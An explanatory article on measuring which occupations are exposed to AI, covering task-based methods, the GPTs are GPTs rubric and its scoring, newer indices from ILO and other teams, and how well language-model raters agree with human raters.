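# Using language models to estimate which occupations are exposed to AI

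## What exposure estimates are and why language models came to make them

An AI exposure estimate is a score for how much artificial intelligence could change the way people in an occupation do their work, usually by saving them time. It is not a forecast of how many of them will lose their jobs. Economists, statistical agencies and think tanks publish these scores for hundreds of occupations at once, and the scores appear in government reports and in research on employment and pay. Until 2023, people made most of the judgements behind them. Since then, researchers have often used language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to do the rating, which means that language models are now used to assess what language models can do. How much to trust the results depends partly on choices economists made long before ChatGPT existed.

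### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The oldest of those choices was to look at tasks instead of whole jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. They took a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks and asked which ones a computer could perform. They concluded that computers could perform "routine" tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. In other tasks computers made people more productive, as when better bibliographic searches help a lawyer do better legal research. A single job can contain both kinds of task. They noted that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out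 the money.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, credit that paper with the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, some of which suit a given technology better than others. This idea allows exposure to be measured as a share. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, define a workplace's exposure as the fraction of its labour that, before AI arrived, went into tasks AI can now do profitably.

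Computing a share requires a list of tasks, and most researchers take theirs from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. Labour market analysts supplied the first entries, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have kept it up to date. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the most influential of the new studies, uses a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to one occupation. O\*NET also groups tasks into about two thousand "detailed work activities", which different occupations share, and groups those into 41 generalized activities. Rating activities is less work than rating tasks, but it hides differences between occupations. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants get the same score for "execute sales or other financial transactions", although the cashier does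 it in person at a window and the merchant sends a confirmation e-mail.

O\*NET was not designed to measure automation, as Frey and Osborne (2013) acknowledge in *The Future of Employment*. They cite a warning from earlier research that used the database to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad. Some of those rankings put lawyers and judges among the most movable workers and made telephone operators and data entry keyers virtually impossible to relocate. Eloundou and colleagues raise the more basic concern that occupations may not break down fully into tasks, and that a task list may leave out skills everyone in the job takes for granted. A better rater would not fix these problems, and they write that if the breakdown misdescribes how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

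### What "exposed" can mean

Writers use "exposure" for at least four different claims: that AI would save time on a task, that it would assist the worker, that it could do the entire job, and that the job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality, and they don't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) distinguishes "augmentative" exposure, in which AI supplements the worker, from "automative" exposure, in which it performs the work. Pew Research Center (2023) counts activities that AI may replace together with those it may aid, and takes no position on whether anyone loses a job.

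Telemarketers come at or near the top of several exposure rankings, but a language model could affect their work in different ways. It could halve the time a telemarketer spends writing up each call, but that saving wouldn't determine who makes the calls. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) imagine a tool that uses the customer's replies to give the caller suggestions in real time. This would help the caller, though the calls might last just as long. They also imagine bots that make the calls themselves, which would automate the work. They chose the word "exposure" because it does not commit them to either outcome.

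Even if bots can handle calls, that doesn't determine what happens to employment. A company may find bots more expensive than staff. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese plants and sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots were presumably just as capable in both countries. Bots may also make calls so cheap that the company makes many more of them and hires people for the parts a bot handles badly.

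Acemoglu and colleagues put these two forces into one equation. For a workplace where AI can fully replace labour within the affected tasks, and where it starts from a small share of costs, the proportional change in ordinary (non-AI) employment $\ell$ is

$$d\ln \ell = \left[-1 + (\varepsilon\rho - 1)\,\pi\right] \times \text{exposure}$$

The $-1$ represents displacement: people stop doing the tasks that AI takes over. The other term is the productivity effect. It grows with $\pi$, the average cost saving in those tasks, with $\rho$, the extent to which the saving reaches the price, and with $\varepsilon$, the response of demand to a lower price. Suppose exposure is 0.2, the cost saving is 30 percent and the saving is fully passed through to prices ($\rho = 1$). If $\varepsilon$ is 3, employment falls by about 8 percent (the bracket is $-0.4$), and if $\varepsilon$ is 5, it rises by about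 4 percent (the bracket is $+0.2$). Exposure is the same in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall.

The effect on demand for labour also depends on how much of the job the technology covers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic switching system, which displaced telephone operators and sharply reduced demand for their labour, with a tool that does expense reports for academic economists. The tool gives the economists more time for their other work, and demand for them may even rise.

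### How researchers measured exposure before 2023

Frey and Osborne judged whole jobs. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, on nine O\*NET variables that they regarded as obstacles to automation, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 0.7 made up 47 percent of US employment, and Frey and Osborne described these as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not forecasting how the mix of jobs would change.

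Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the attention to whole jobs was misplaced. They wrote a rubric (written instructions for raters) with 23 statements about whether machine learning suits an activity. Online crowd workers rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale for 2,069 work activities. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Average scores for occupations ranged only from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so modest rating errors could move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

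In 2020, the economist Michael Webb tried to use patents to measure what AI can do. He extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. Jobs with more overlap scored higher, and wastewater treatment operators scored highest. The method used no panel of raters, but it still depends on the judgement that patents are a fair record of AI's abilities. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, suspect that they are not, since inventors can patent a robot or a scientific instrument more easily than a software layer on top of a language model.

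Felten and colleagues worked from abilities. In 2021 they had listed ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and asked about 2,000 crowd workers how each related to 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe jobs. Adding up the ten answers gives an exposure $A_j$ for each ability $j$. An occupation $k$ then scores the weighted average

$$\text{exposure}_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

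where $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are the ability's prevalence and importance in that occupation. In March 2023 they recomputed everything with language modelling as the only application that counts. The new scores correlate with the old at 0.979, which sounds like no change at all. Yet only four of the twenty most exposed occupations stayed in the top twenty. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors in first place, and fourteen of the twenty were now kinds of college teacher. Two sets of scores can agree almost perfectly overall and still differ on the short list that newspapers print.

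Measures from different teams agree much less than that. Steele and Cruz compared the scores of Webb, of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and of Frey and Osborne, and found very little correspondence among them. Frey and Osborne's scores fall steeply as salaries rise, those of Felten and colleagues increase, and those from the machine learning rubric show no relation to salary. Some of the disagreement reflects when each measure was made and which technology it considered. Frey and Osborne wrote before language models could produce fluent prose, and they treated creative work as safe for decades. Some of it also comes from what each team decided to count. The machine learning rubric gave a task a lower score if mistakes in it would have serious consequences, and later measures mostly do not.

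### Why language models took over the rating

Human rating is slow and expensive. According to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people scored each activity for the machine learning rubric. With 23 statements and 2,069 activities, that makes nearly 476,000 answers. Rating all 19,265 tasks the same way would take more than four million. This is a good reason to rate activities and let the tasks inherit the scores, even though the casino cashier and the online merchant then get the same number.

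Eloundou and colleagues still had people rate the activities and a subset of the tasks. Then they gave a similar rubric to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and had it label every task, each paired with its occupation. One of the main contributions they claimed was showing that a language model can produce such measurements "efficiently and at scale." A research group without a budget for annotators can label a national task list with a short program. It can then rerun the program with a better model, another country's occupations, or a different definition of exposure, each of which would require a new project if people did the rating.

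Another, less practical argument for using language models was that raters who know AI well seldom know the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their annotators, who had experience reviewing model outputs, did not come from a wide range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar work. A language model has at least been trained on some text about most occupations, though this doesn't establish that it can estimate how long a task takes or how much of it a model could do.

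### Reliability, validity and use

Cheap ratings are useful only if they are reliable and valid, two properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how similar the ratings are when someone repeats them or changes the rater or the wording. Validity is whether the ratings measure what their makers say they measure. Reliable ratings can still be invalid, because a rater can make the same mistake every time.

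Frey and Osborne tested how well their classifier could reproduce their own labels. They trained it on half of the 70 labelled occupations, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They concluded that their judgements were systematically related to the O\*NET variables, which is fair, but the judgements could still be wrong. They acknowledged that one can tell whether a job is truly computerisable only after it has happened. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the labellers had marked restaurant servers as not automatable, while the classifier gave them a 94 percent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne meant the classifier to correct mistaken labels, so this could be a correction or a mistake, and the data don't show which. The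 same critique objects to their choice of the 70 occupations about which they felt most confident. If all the raters share an error, neither their agreement nor averaging over more raters of the same kind removes it.

*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the think tank the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, says more bluntly that all such scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". It advises readers to find out how the scores were made, by whom or what, and under which assumptions. That is sound advice for older and newer measures alike. It also matters whether another rater, or the same one on another day, would return the same scores, whether high scores go to the tasks where AI really saves time, and what the user needs the scores for. A student comparing two careers needs only the ranking to be right. A ministry that wants to know how many workers to retrain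 also needs the level of exposure to be right. An economist who relates exposure to wages can tolerate a good deal of random error, but not a rater that overrates the exposure of well-paid jobs.

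## How a language model produces an exposure score

Many of the exposure scores that language models produce follow a method from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a shorter form in *Science* in 2024. A rater reads one task at a time and gives it a label, and a simple formula turns an occupation's labels into a number between 0 and 1. Most of the judgement goes into the rater's instructions, where small choices have large effects on the results.

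### What the rater decides

For computer systems engineers, one O\*NET task reads "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems." GPT-4 sees only this sentence and the occupation's title, and has to guess how long the monitoring takes and what software the engineer already uses. It then chooses one of four labels:

- E0 (no exposure): a language model would not cut the time for the task by at least half, or would do so only at a loss of quality.
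- E1 (direct exposure): a worker using the model through a plain interface such as ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality.
- E2 (exposure through added software): the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
- E3 (exposure through images): the saving would come from a language model together with a system that can view, caption and create images.

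Eloundou and colleagues use E3 only to make labelling easier, and count it as E2 in all their analyses. "Equal quality" means that the person receiving the work would not notice, or would not care, that a language model had helped.

They call the 50 percent cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their own trial labelling, it corresponded closely to whether the technology could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. Because a saving of 45 percent counts for nothing and a saving of 50 percent counts as much as one of 95 percent, converting the scores into hours saved requires further assumptions.

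### The model and the worker in the instructions

Raters also need to know which language model they are judging. Eloundou and colleagues told them to consider OpenAI's most powerful one and listed its limits as of early 2023. It reads and writes text, handles about 2,000 words of context, and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. Raters imagine a user with average expertise in the occupation who has a laptop with a microphone and speakers, plus any software and hardware the task mentions, but no other physical tools.

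These limits determine the boundary between E1 and E2. The rubric's examples of E2 include summarising documents longer than 2,000 words, retrieving current facts from the internet and searching an organisation's own files, because these required extra software at the time. Ordinary chatbots can now do them. A rater who applied the same definitions to a current chatbot would therefore move many tasks from E2 to E1, even if the jobs had not changed.

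E2 also has a looser test than E1. The rater only has to find it "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time the task takes. The rater doesn't have to consider what the software would cost to build or whether any employer would want it.

The prompt ends with five labelled examples, some of which are odd. One gives the label E1 to a task of computer and information research scientists, applying theoretical expertise and innovation to create new technology, on the grounds that a model can learn theory in training and that the principles fit into a text input. The explanation omits how long the research takes and how much of that time a chatbot would save. GPT-4 later labelled every task of mathematicians E1, but it is unclear whether this example influenced those labels.

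In another example, negotiating purchases or contracts gets E2 because both parties could give their views to a language model and have it resolve the dispute. Yet the same rubric assigns E0 to tasks that require a high degree of human interaction. Booking a restaurant table also gets E2, although, according to the explanation, booking software already exists and it's unclear what a language model would add. These examples affect how strictly a language model applies the definitions.

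### Tuning the prompt

Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a modified version of the human annotators' rubric. They had labelled a sample of tasks themselves, and they adjusted the rubric to bring GPT-4's labels closer to their own. They report that GPT-4's labels are sensitive to the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt, the choice of examples and the definitions of key terms.

Some tuning of this kind is hard to avoid, since a researcher needs to check that the model is applying the instructions as intended. But part of GPT-4's agreement with people then comes from the tuning, so that part is not independent evidence that either is right. If the researchers overrated what language models could do, the tuned prompt would tend to spread that error across the whole task list.

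For the human labels, the researchers labelled the work activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity, and hired annotators labelled the rest, mostly without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. The researchers then derived the task labels from the activity labels. GPT-4 always received both the task and the occupation, so the two sets of labels differ in the information the raters had as well as in who the raters were. Eloundou and colleagues present the human labels as their primary results but regard neither set as definitive.

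### From labels to a score

Let $E_1$ be the share of an occupation's tasks with the label E1, and $E_2$ the share with the label E2 (including E3). The study defines three summary scores:

$$\alpha = E_1 \qquad\qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2 \qquad\qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

Alpha counts only tasks the language model could speed up by itself, and Eloundou and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. Zeta is their upper bound because it treats all the imagined software as if it already existed. Beta, their default score, gives E2 tasks half weight because firms would first have to invest in the software. The half weight is a convention that isn't derived from data on what such software costs.

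The symbols vary between versions. The upper bound is $\zeta$ in the 2023 paper and gamma in the data files that accompany the study. Other researchers use the labels instead of the symbols. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, a Danish study, selects its occupations by "Direct Exposure (E1)", which corresponds to alpha. That makes sense for a study of one chatbot, since E2 tasks by definition need more than a chatbot alone.

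Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, and the rater labels two of them E1, four E2 and four E0. The first row of the table gives the occupation's scores, and the second shows how they change if the rater relabels one E0 task as E1.

| | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two E1, four E2, four E0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One E0 task relabelled E1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Original labels, but both E1 tasks are supplemental | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

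The choice of summary alone can triple the score. The single changed label moves beta from 0.4 to 0.5, a common threshold for calling an occupation highly exposed. Real occupations have about twenty tasks on average, so one such change usually moves beta by about 0.05, which is still enough to reclassify an occupation close to the threshold.

The last row shows the effect of weights. O\*NET marks each task as "core" or "supplemental" to its occupation. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight in some of the paper's results and weight all tasks equally in others. With the double weighting, beta drops to 0.33 if both E1 tasks in the example are supplemental and the other eight are core. The researchers found that the choice of weights made no meaningful difference to their findings overall, but it can matter for a single occupation. They call it curious that barbers get a reasonably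 high score when the importance of tasks is ignored.

### What drives the headline numbers

Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many workers are in exposed occupations by matching the scores to employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which mostly leave out the self-employed. They estimated that around 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where at least 10 percent of tasks are exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are. They also estimated that a language model alone would significantly speed up about 15 percent of all tasks, and that added software would raise that share to between 47 and 56 percent. The table shows how these figures relate to the three scores.

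| | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks, human labels | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Average over all tasks, GPT-4 labels | 14% | 35% | 56% |
| Workers in occupations that score about half or more | 3% | 19% | 49% |

The 80 percent figure is high largely because its threshold is low. It uses beta, so an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks qualifies if one of them is E1 or if two are E2. We can conclude from it that few jobs consist entirely of work that language models can't help with, but not that 80 percent of workers will notice much of a change.

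The 19 percent figure depends on the half weight for E2. It would be 3 percent with no weight on added software and 49 percent with full weight. The usual phrase "at least half of their tasks" is also misleading, because the figure is based on beta. The occupation in the worked example has six exposed tasks out of ten, but its beta is 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold. An occupation whose tasks are all E2 has a beta of 0.5 and meets the threshold, even though a language model alone would not halve the time for any of them.

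The 15 percent figure assumes that workers use the early-2023 model, with its limits, and no extra software. The figure of 47 to 56 percent assumes that someone builds all the software that raters found easy to imagine. The lower end of that range is the human raters' average and the upper end is GPT-4's, so the range is not a margin of error. If both kinds of rater overestimate what such software could do, the true figure is below 47 percent.

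The abstract of the *Science* version drops the middle score and reports the two extremes. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 1.8 percent of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included. These two figures are more informative than the 19 percent because readers can see that nearly all the high exposure comes from software that mostly didn't exist yet.

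Later users have to choose among these figures, and they don't always keep the original definition of exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) draws on the same task classification but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least 50 percent of its activities, which gives 42 percent of jobs. Both definitions use a 50 percent threshold, but the labels were only meant to show that AI could halve the time a task takes, a much weaker claim than that AI could automate it.

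Better-paid occupations generally score higher. With human labels, survey researchers have the highest beta (0.84), followed by writers and authors, then interpreters and translators. Thirty-four occupations have no exposed tasks on any of the measures, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks.

### A snapshot of early 2023

Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their scores measured what was technically feasible at the time and could not account for later developments in the technology. The scores are still in use, and Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that other studies often leave out the original paper's stated limits when they reuse the numbers. By their calculation, the best models now score 26 percent higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The percentage means little because the scale's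 zero point is set by convention, but the exposure scores clearly describe a much weaker technology than the one now in use.

Lund and colleagues also stress that O\*NET describes American jobs in American terms. It has no separate category for the data workers who help to build AI systems, many of whom work in poorer countries. Researchers in other countries must match its occupations to their own national lists, and they lose some occupations or some accuracy when they do.

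Rerunning the rubric with a newer model would not solve the first problem, because its instructions describe a model from early 2023. Several teams have therefore changed the question.

### Rating the same work at several stages of AI

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses a score designed to change as AI improves. It describes four stages of the technology: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out work in several steps. It dates the spread of the last three at work to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate the same work once for each stage.

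Raters score subtasks rather than whole tasks. For example, preparing a tax return involves gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission, and AI may be good at only some of these. Dominski and colleagues had one language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each one's share of the task's time. Every rater at every stage uses this same list, so differences in the scores cannot come from differences in how the task was split, but an error in the list affects every rater's scores.

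For each subtask, the raters answer three questions. How much of the time could AI save? Could AI complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person? And does a person keep an advantage, because the subtask needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement? Averages weighted by time give three percentages for the whole task, $A$ (time saved), $B$ (completed by AI alone) and $C$ (human advantage). The exposure score at stage $s$ is

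$$E(s) = \frac{A(s) + B(s) + \left(100 - C(s)\right)}{3}$$

Suppose AI could save 60 percent of a task's time and complete 30 percent of it alone, and people keep an advantage in 50 percent of it. The score is then $(60 + 30 + 50)/3$, or about 47. Because the formula averages three different quantities, the score is not a percentage of any one thing. The researchers average this score over the three models and then over an occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that more workers report as part of their job.

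The average occupation scores about 12 at the first stage, 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The share of tasks that score 50 or more rises from 8 percent with chatbots to 41 percent with agents. A score from the chatbot era might therefore substantially understate exposure to later systems. However, recent models did all the rating, so the scores for earlier stages are reconstructions based on a written description of what AI could do then.

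Dominski and colleagues describe exposure as what AI can do rather than whether it is adopted, but their procedure blurs this distinction somewhat. For both time saved and completion, each model gives one answer based on the technology alone and another that accounts for economic, regulatory and organisational constraints, and the researchers keep the lower answer. A score can therefore be low because AI cannot do the work or because a regulation restricts its use.

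### Rating what AI could learn

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) consider what AI may be able to do in the future. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. This works best when a computer can simulate the task without much computing power and check the result. Their index measures how well each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks meets conditions like these.

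The rater, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the main version, first decides whether the task irreducibly requires a body. If it does, the task scores 0, and this happens to 43.9 percent of scored tasks. The rater gives the remaining tasks between 1 and 10 points on each of eight dimensions. These include how objectively someone could verify the result, how easily software could simulate the setting, how soon and how precisely feedback arrives, and whether the task leaves behind a product to inspect. With $\bar S$ as the average of the eight, the task's score is

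$$RL = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance.

Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. The index correlates strongly with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, but some occupations rank differently. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank low on exposure to language models because their work involves little text, but they rank high here because much of that work consists of monitoring and control that software can simulate and check. Musicians and chief executives rank lower here than in *GPTs are GPTs*. The rater's score for a task also depends on the occupation. For example, drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary but can be a strategic decision for a chief executive.

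A plain average of the eight dimensions is questionable. A task with no means of verification (1 point) and perfect marks on the other seven dimensions would score 87.5, even though reinforcement learning can hardly begin without some way to score an attempt. Such cases should be rare, because the dimensions mostly rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69 percent of their variation.

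Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink consider their index a more direct proxy for automation than most, because companies build these training environments so that a system can do a task on its own. They don't claim that it predicts employment. The score is still a language model's rating of task descriptions, and producing it doesn't require building a training environment.

### Rating how well AI could do the task

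*Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader and vaguer question. It asks how well AI could perform each task on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without mentioning time saved. "AI" here covers language models, image processing and robots. The raters were three small open models (Mistral, OpenChat and Orca Mini, each with about seven billion parameters). Anyone can download them, so other researchers can repeat the procedure exactly.

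Each task gets the rating that at least two of the three models gave, or the lowest rating if all three differ. For directing a company's support services, the ratings were 4, 4 and 3, so the task scores 4. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the product of each task's relevance, importance and frequency in O\*NET.

The models also had to explain their ratings, and the explanations sometimes contradict the ratings. In one example from Colombo and colleagues, Mistral rates vacuuming and washing a taxi at 1, the lowest mark, but its explanation is that robots are best suited to this task because they can physically do the cleaning.

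This is a problem for their second index, which is supposed to measure replacement. Another language model condenses the three explanations into one summary, and a larger model reads the summary and rates AI's involvement from 1 (none) to 5 (complete replacement of the human). Any confusion in the explanations therefore carries over into the replacement score. The two indices are highly correlated, but they separate some groups. For instance, most teachers score high on exposure and low on replacement.

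Their best-known result is that about a third of US employment is highly exposed. They defined "highly exposed" as the top third of the score distribution, and the occupations in that third employ 34 percent of workers, so the result would have been the same if every rating had been one point lower. The finding that 88 percent of these workers are in high-skill jobs is more informative, because it depends on which occupations score highest and the cut-off does not guarantee it.

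### Extending the judgements of workers and experts

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, needed scores that apply across countries. Its 2023 index used GPT-4 to score tasks from the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the index in *Generative AI and jobs a refined global index of occupational exposure* and gave people a larger role. The new version covers nearly 30,000 tasks, according to eTrade for all. Párraga Pérez (2025), in a summary of the same title, says its sources include Polish labour data, worker surveys and expert reviews.

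Language models still do part of the rating, but in a different role. *ILO Working Paper*, a summary from the European University Institute (EUI), describes them as extrapolating from the survey answers and acting as "impartial arbiters" where experts and workers disagree. In effect, the model estimates what people would have said about tasks they did not rate. This ties the scores to the views of people who know the jobs, but a language model may not be impartial about what language models can do.

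The ILO sorts occupations into four gradients of exposure, plus categories for minimal exposure and no exposure. Párraga Pérez reports that about 25 percent of workers worldwide have jobs with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the highest gradient. These figures are not comparable with the American 80 and 19 percent, because the categories, task lists and questions all differ. The ILO's approach also starts from Polish job descriptions, which may fit a clerk in Nairobi no better than American ones do.

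| Index | What the language model estimates | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model, alone or with added software, would halve the time | One of four labels |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | How workers and experts would rate further tasks | A task score, sorted into gradients for occupations |
| Colombo and colleagues | How well AI, including robots, could do the task | 1 to 5 |
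| Dominski and colleagues | Time saved, completion without a person, and human advantage at each stage of AI | Average of three percentages |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | How suitable the task is for reinforcement learning | 0 to 100 |

### When tasks do not add up to a job

All five designs score an occupation by combining scores for its parts. Eloundou and colleagues cautioned that a job may be more than its list of tasks, and their concern about their own method applies to all five. They add that some tasks can't be started until others are finished. An inspector's report might take half as long to write with a language model, but the inspector can't start it before visiting the site. If the visits take up most of the week, faster reports will hardly increase the number of inspections. None of the formulas above has a term for this dependence between tasks. Splitting tasks into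 subtasks, as Dominski and colleagues do, gives a more detailed list but doesn't record which step holds up the others.

An occupation's score also ignores differences between workplaces. *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms* calculates a score for each company from the occupation scores and the number of people the company employs in each occupation. The company scores therefore reflect differences in staffing, such as a software company employing more programmers than a haulage firm. But an accountant is given the same score at both, even if the two companies' accounts and existing software differ.

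## How far language models agree with human raters

Researchers can check a language model's exposure ratings by having people rate the same tasks and comparing the labels. In the best-known comparison, from *GPTs are GPTs*, the human raters (Eloundou and colleagues and the annotators they hired) chose the same label as GPT-4 for 65.6 percent of tasks. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports this as 66 percent agreement across 2,087 work activities, but GPT-4 rated tasks, not activities. Whether 66 percent is a good result depends on how often people and GPT-4 would have agreed by chance.

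### Agreement by chance

Suppose two raters each label 80 percent of tasks "not exposed", choosing those tasks at random without reading them. Both will choose "not exposed" for 64 percent of tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and "exposed" for 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68 percent of tasks by chance.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

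Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two careless raters would get 0.

Eloundou and colleagues report the observed agreement, and their average scores show how often people and GPT-4 used each label, so we can calculate kappa approximately. People gave the label E1 (a language model alone would halve the time) to 15 percent of tasks, and GPT-4 gave it to 14 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86, or about 75 percent. The observed agreement was 80.8 percent, so kappa is (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23. The table gives the same calculation for the other two scores.

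| Question | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task E1? (alpha) | 80.8% | 75% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Is it E0, E1 or E2? (beta) | 65.6% | 39% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Is it exposed at all? (zeta) | 82.1% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

GPT-4's raw rates of agreement with human raters are almost the same for alpha and zeta, but the agreement on zeta is far better. For alpha, a rater who never used the label E1 would match the human labels on 85 percent of tasks, more than GPT-4 did.

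People and GPT-4 gave the E1 label about equally often, but mostly to different tasks. The published figures imply that only about 5 percent of all tasks received it from both, so GPT-4 gave E1 to roughly a third of the tasks that people did. But GPT-4 labeled as exposed about nine in ten of the tasks that people considered exposed in either way.

People and GPT-4 largely agree on which tasks language models could speed up with added software, but largely disagree on which of those tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself. The results of studies that use E1 alone, such as the Danish study of ChatGPT adoption, could therefore depend heavily on whose labels they use.

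Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators mostly labelled general work activities, while GPT-4 saw each task with its occupation. Eloundou and colleagues tried several ways of converting activity labels into task labels. Even the method that chose a human label matching GPT-4's whenever one existed changed the agreement little. They also collected additional labels for tasks with significant disagreement. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it can't correct tasks on which everyone made the same mistake, because those tasks don't get additional labels.

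### Where people and GPT-4 differed

Many of these differences cancel out in an occupation's average. Eloundou and colleagues found that human and GPT-4 ratings agreed closely at the occupation level. Wages and older measures of automation and AI exposure accounted for 71 percent of the variation in their human-rated scores and 69 percent in the GPT-4-rated ones.

The agreement is weaker at the top of the ranking. The five occupations with the highest beta on GPT-4's labels are mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks, and none of them is in the top five on the human labels. GPT-4 also labelled every task as exposed, with or without added software, in 86 occupations, while the human raters did so in 15.

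The human and GPT-4 labels also differ on who is directly exposed (E1). O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much preparation they require. In jobs that take a few months to a year to learn, people labelled 7 percent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labelled 12 percent. In jobs that usually require a master's degree or more, people labelled 23 percent E1 and GPT-4 labelled 13 percent. A researcher using the human labels would conclude that chatbots alone affect highly educated workers about three times as much as workers with little training, but one using GPT-4's labels would find almost no difference. When exposure through added software is also counted, the more educated group is much more exposed under both sets of labels, and the gap is larger under GPT-4's.

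Eloundou and colleagues did not study the causes of disagreement rigorously, but they noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating certain kinds of task. In some, such as meetings and negotiations, a language model could help only if several people changed their habits. In others, such as counselling, a regulation or norm requires human judgement or empathy. Raters also had trouble with tasks that existing technology can already automate, such as making reservations. Knowing more about AI would not settle most of these cases. For example, a rater can be sure that a chatbot would give good advice and still not know whether counselling counts as exposed when clients expect a person.

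GPT-4's labels also depended on the wording of the prompt. A slightly different version of the rubric changed its label for 24 percent of tasks and lowered the average beta score across occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. The human average was 0.29, so rewording the prompt changed the average more than replacing GPT-4 with human raters would have.

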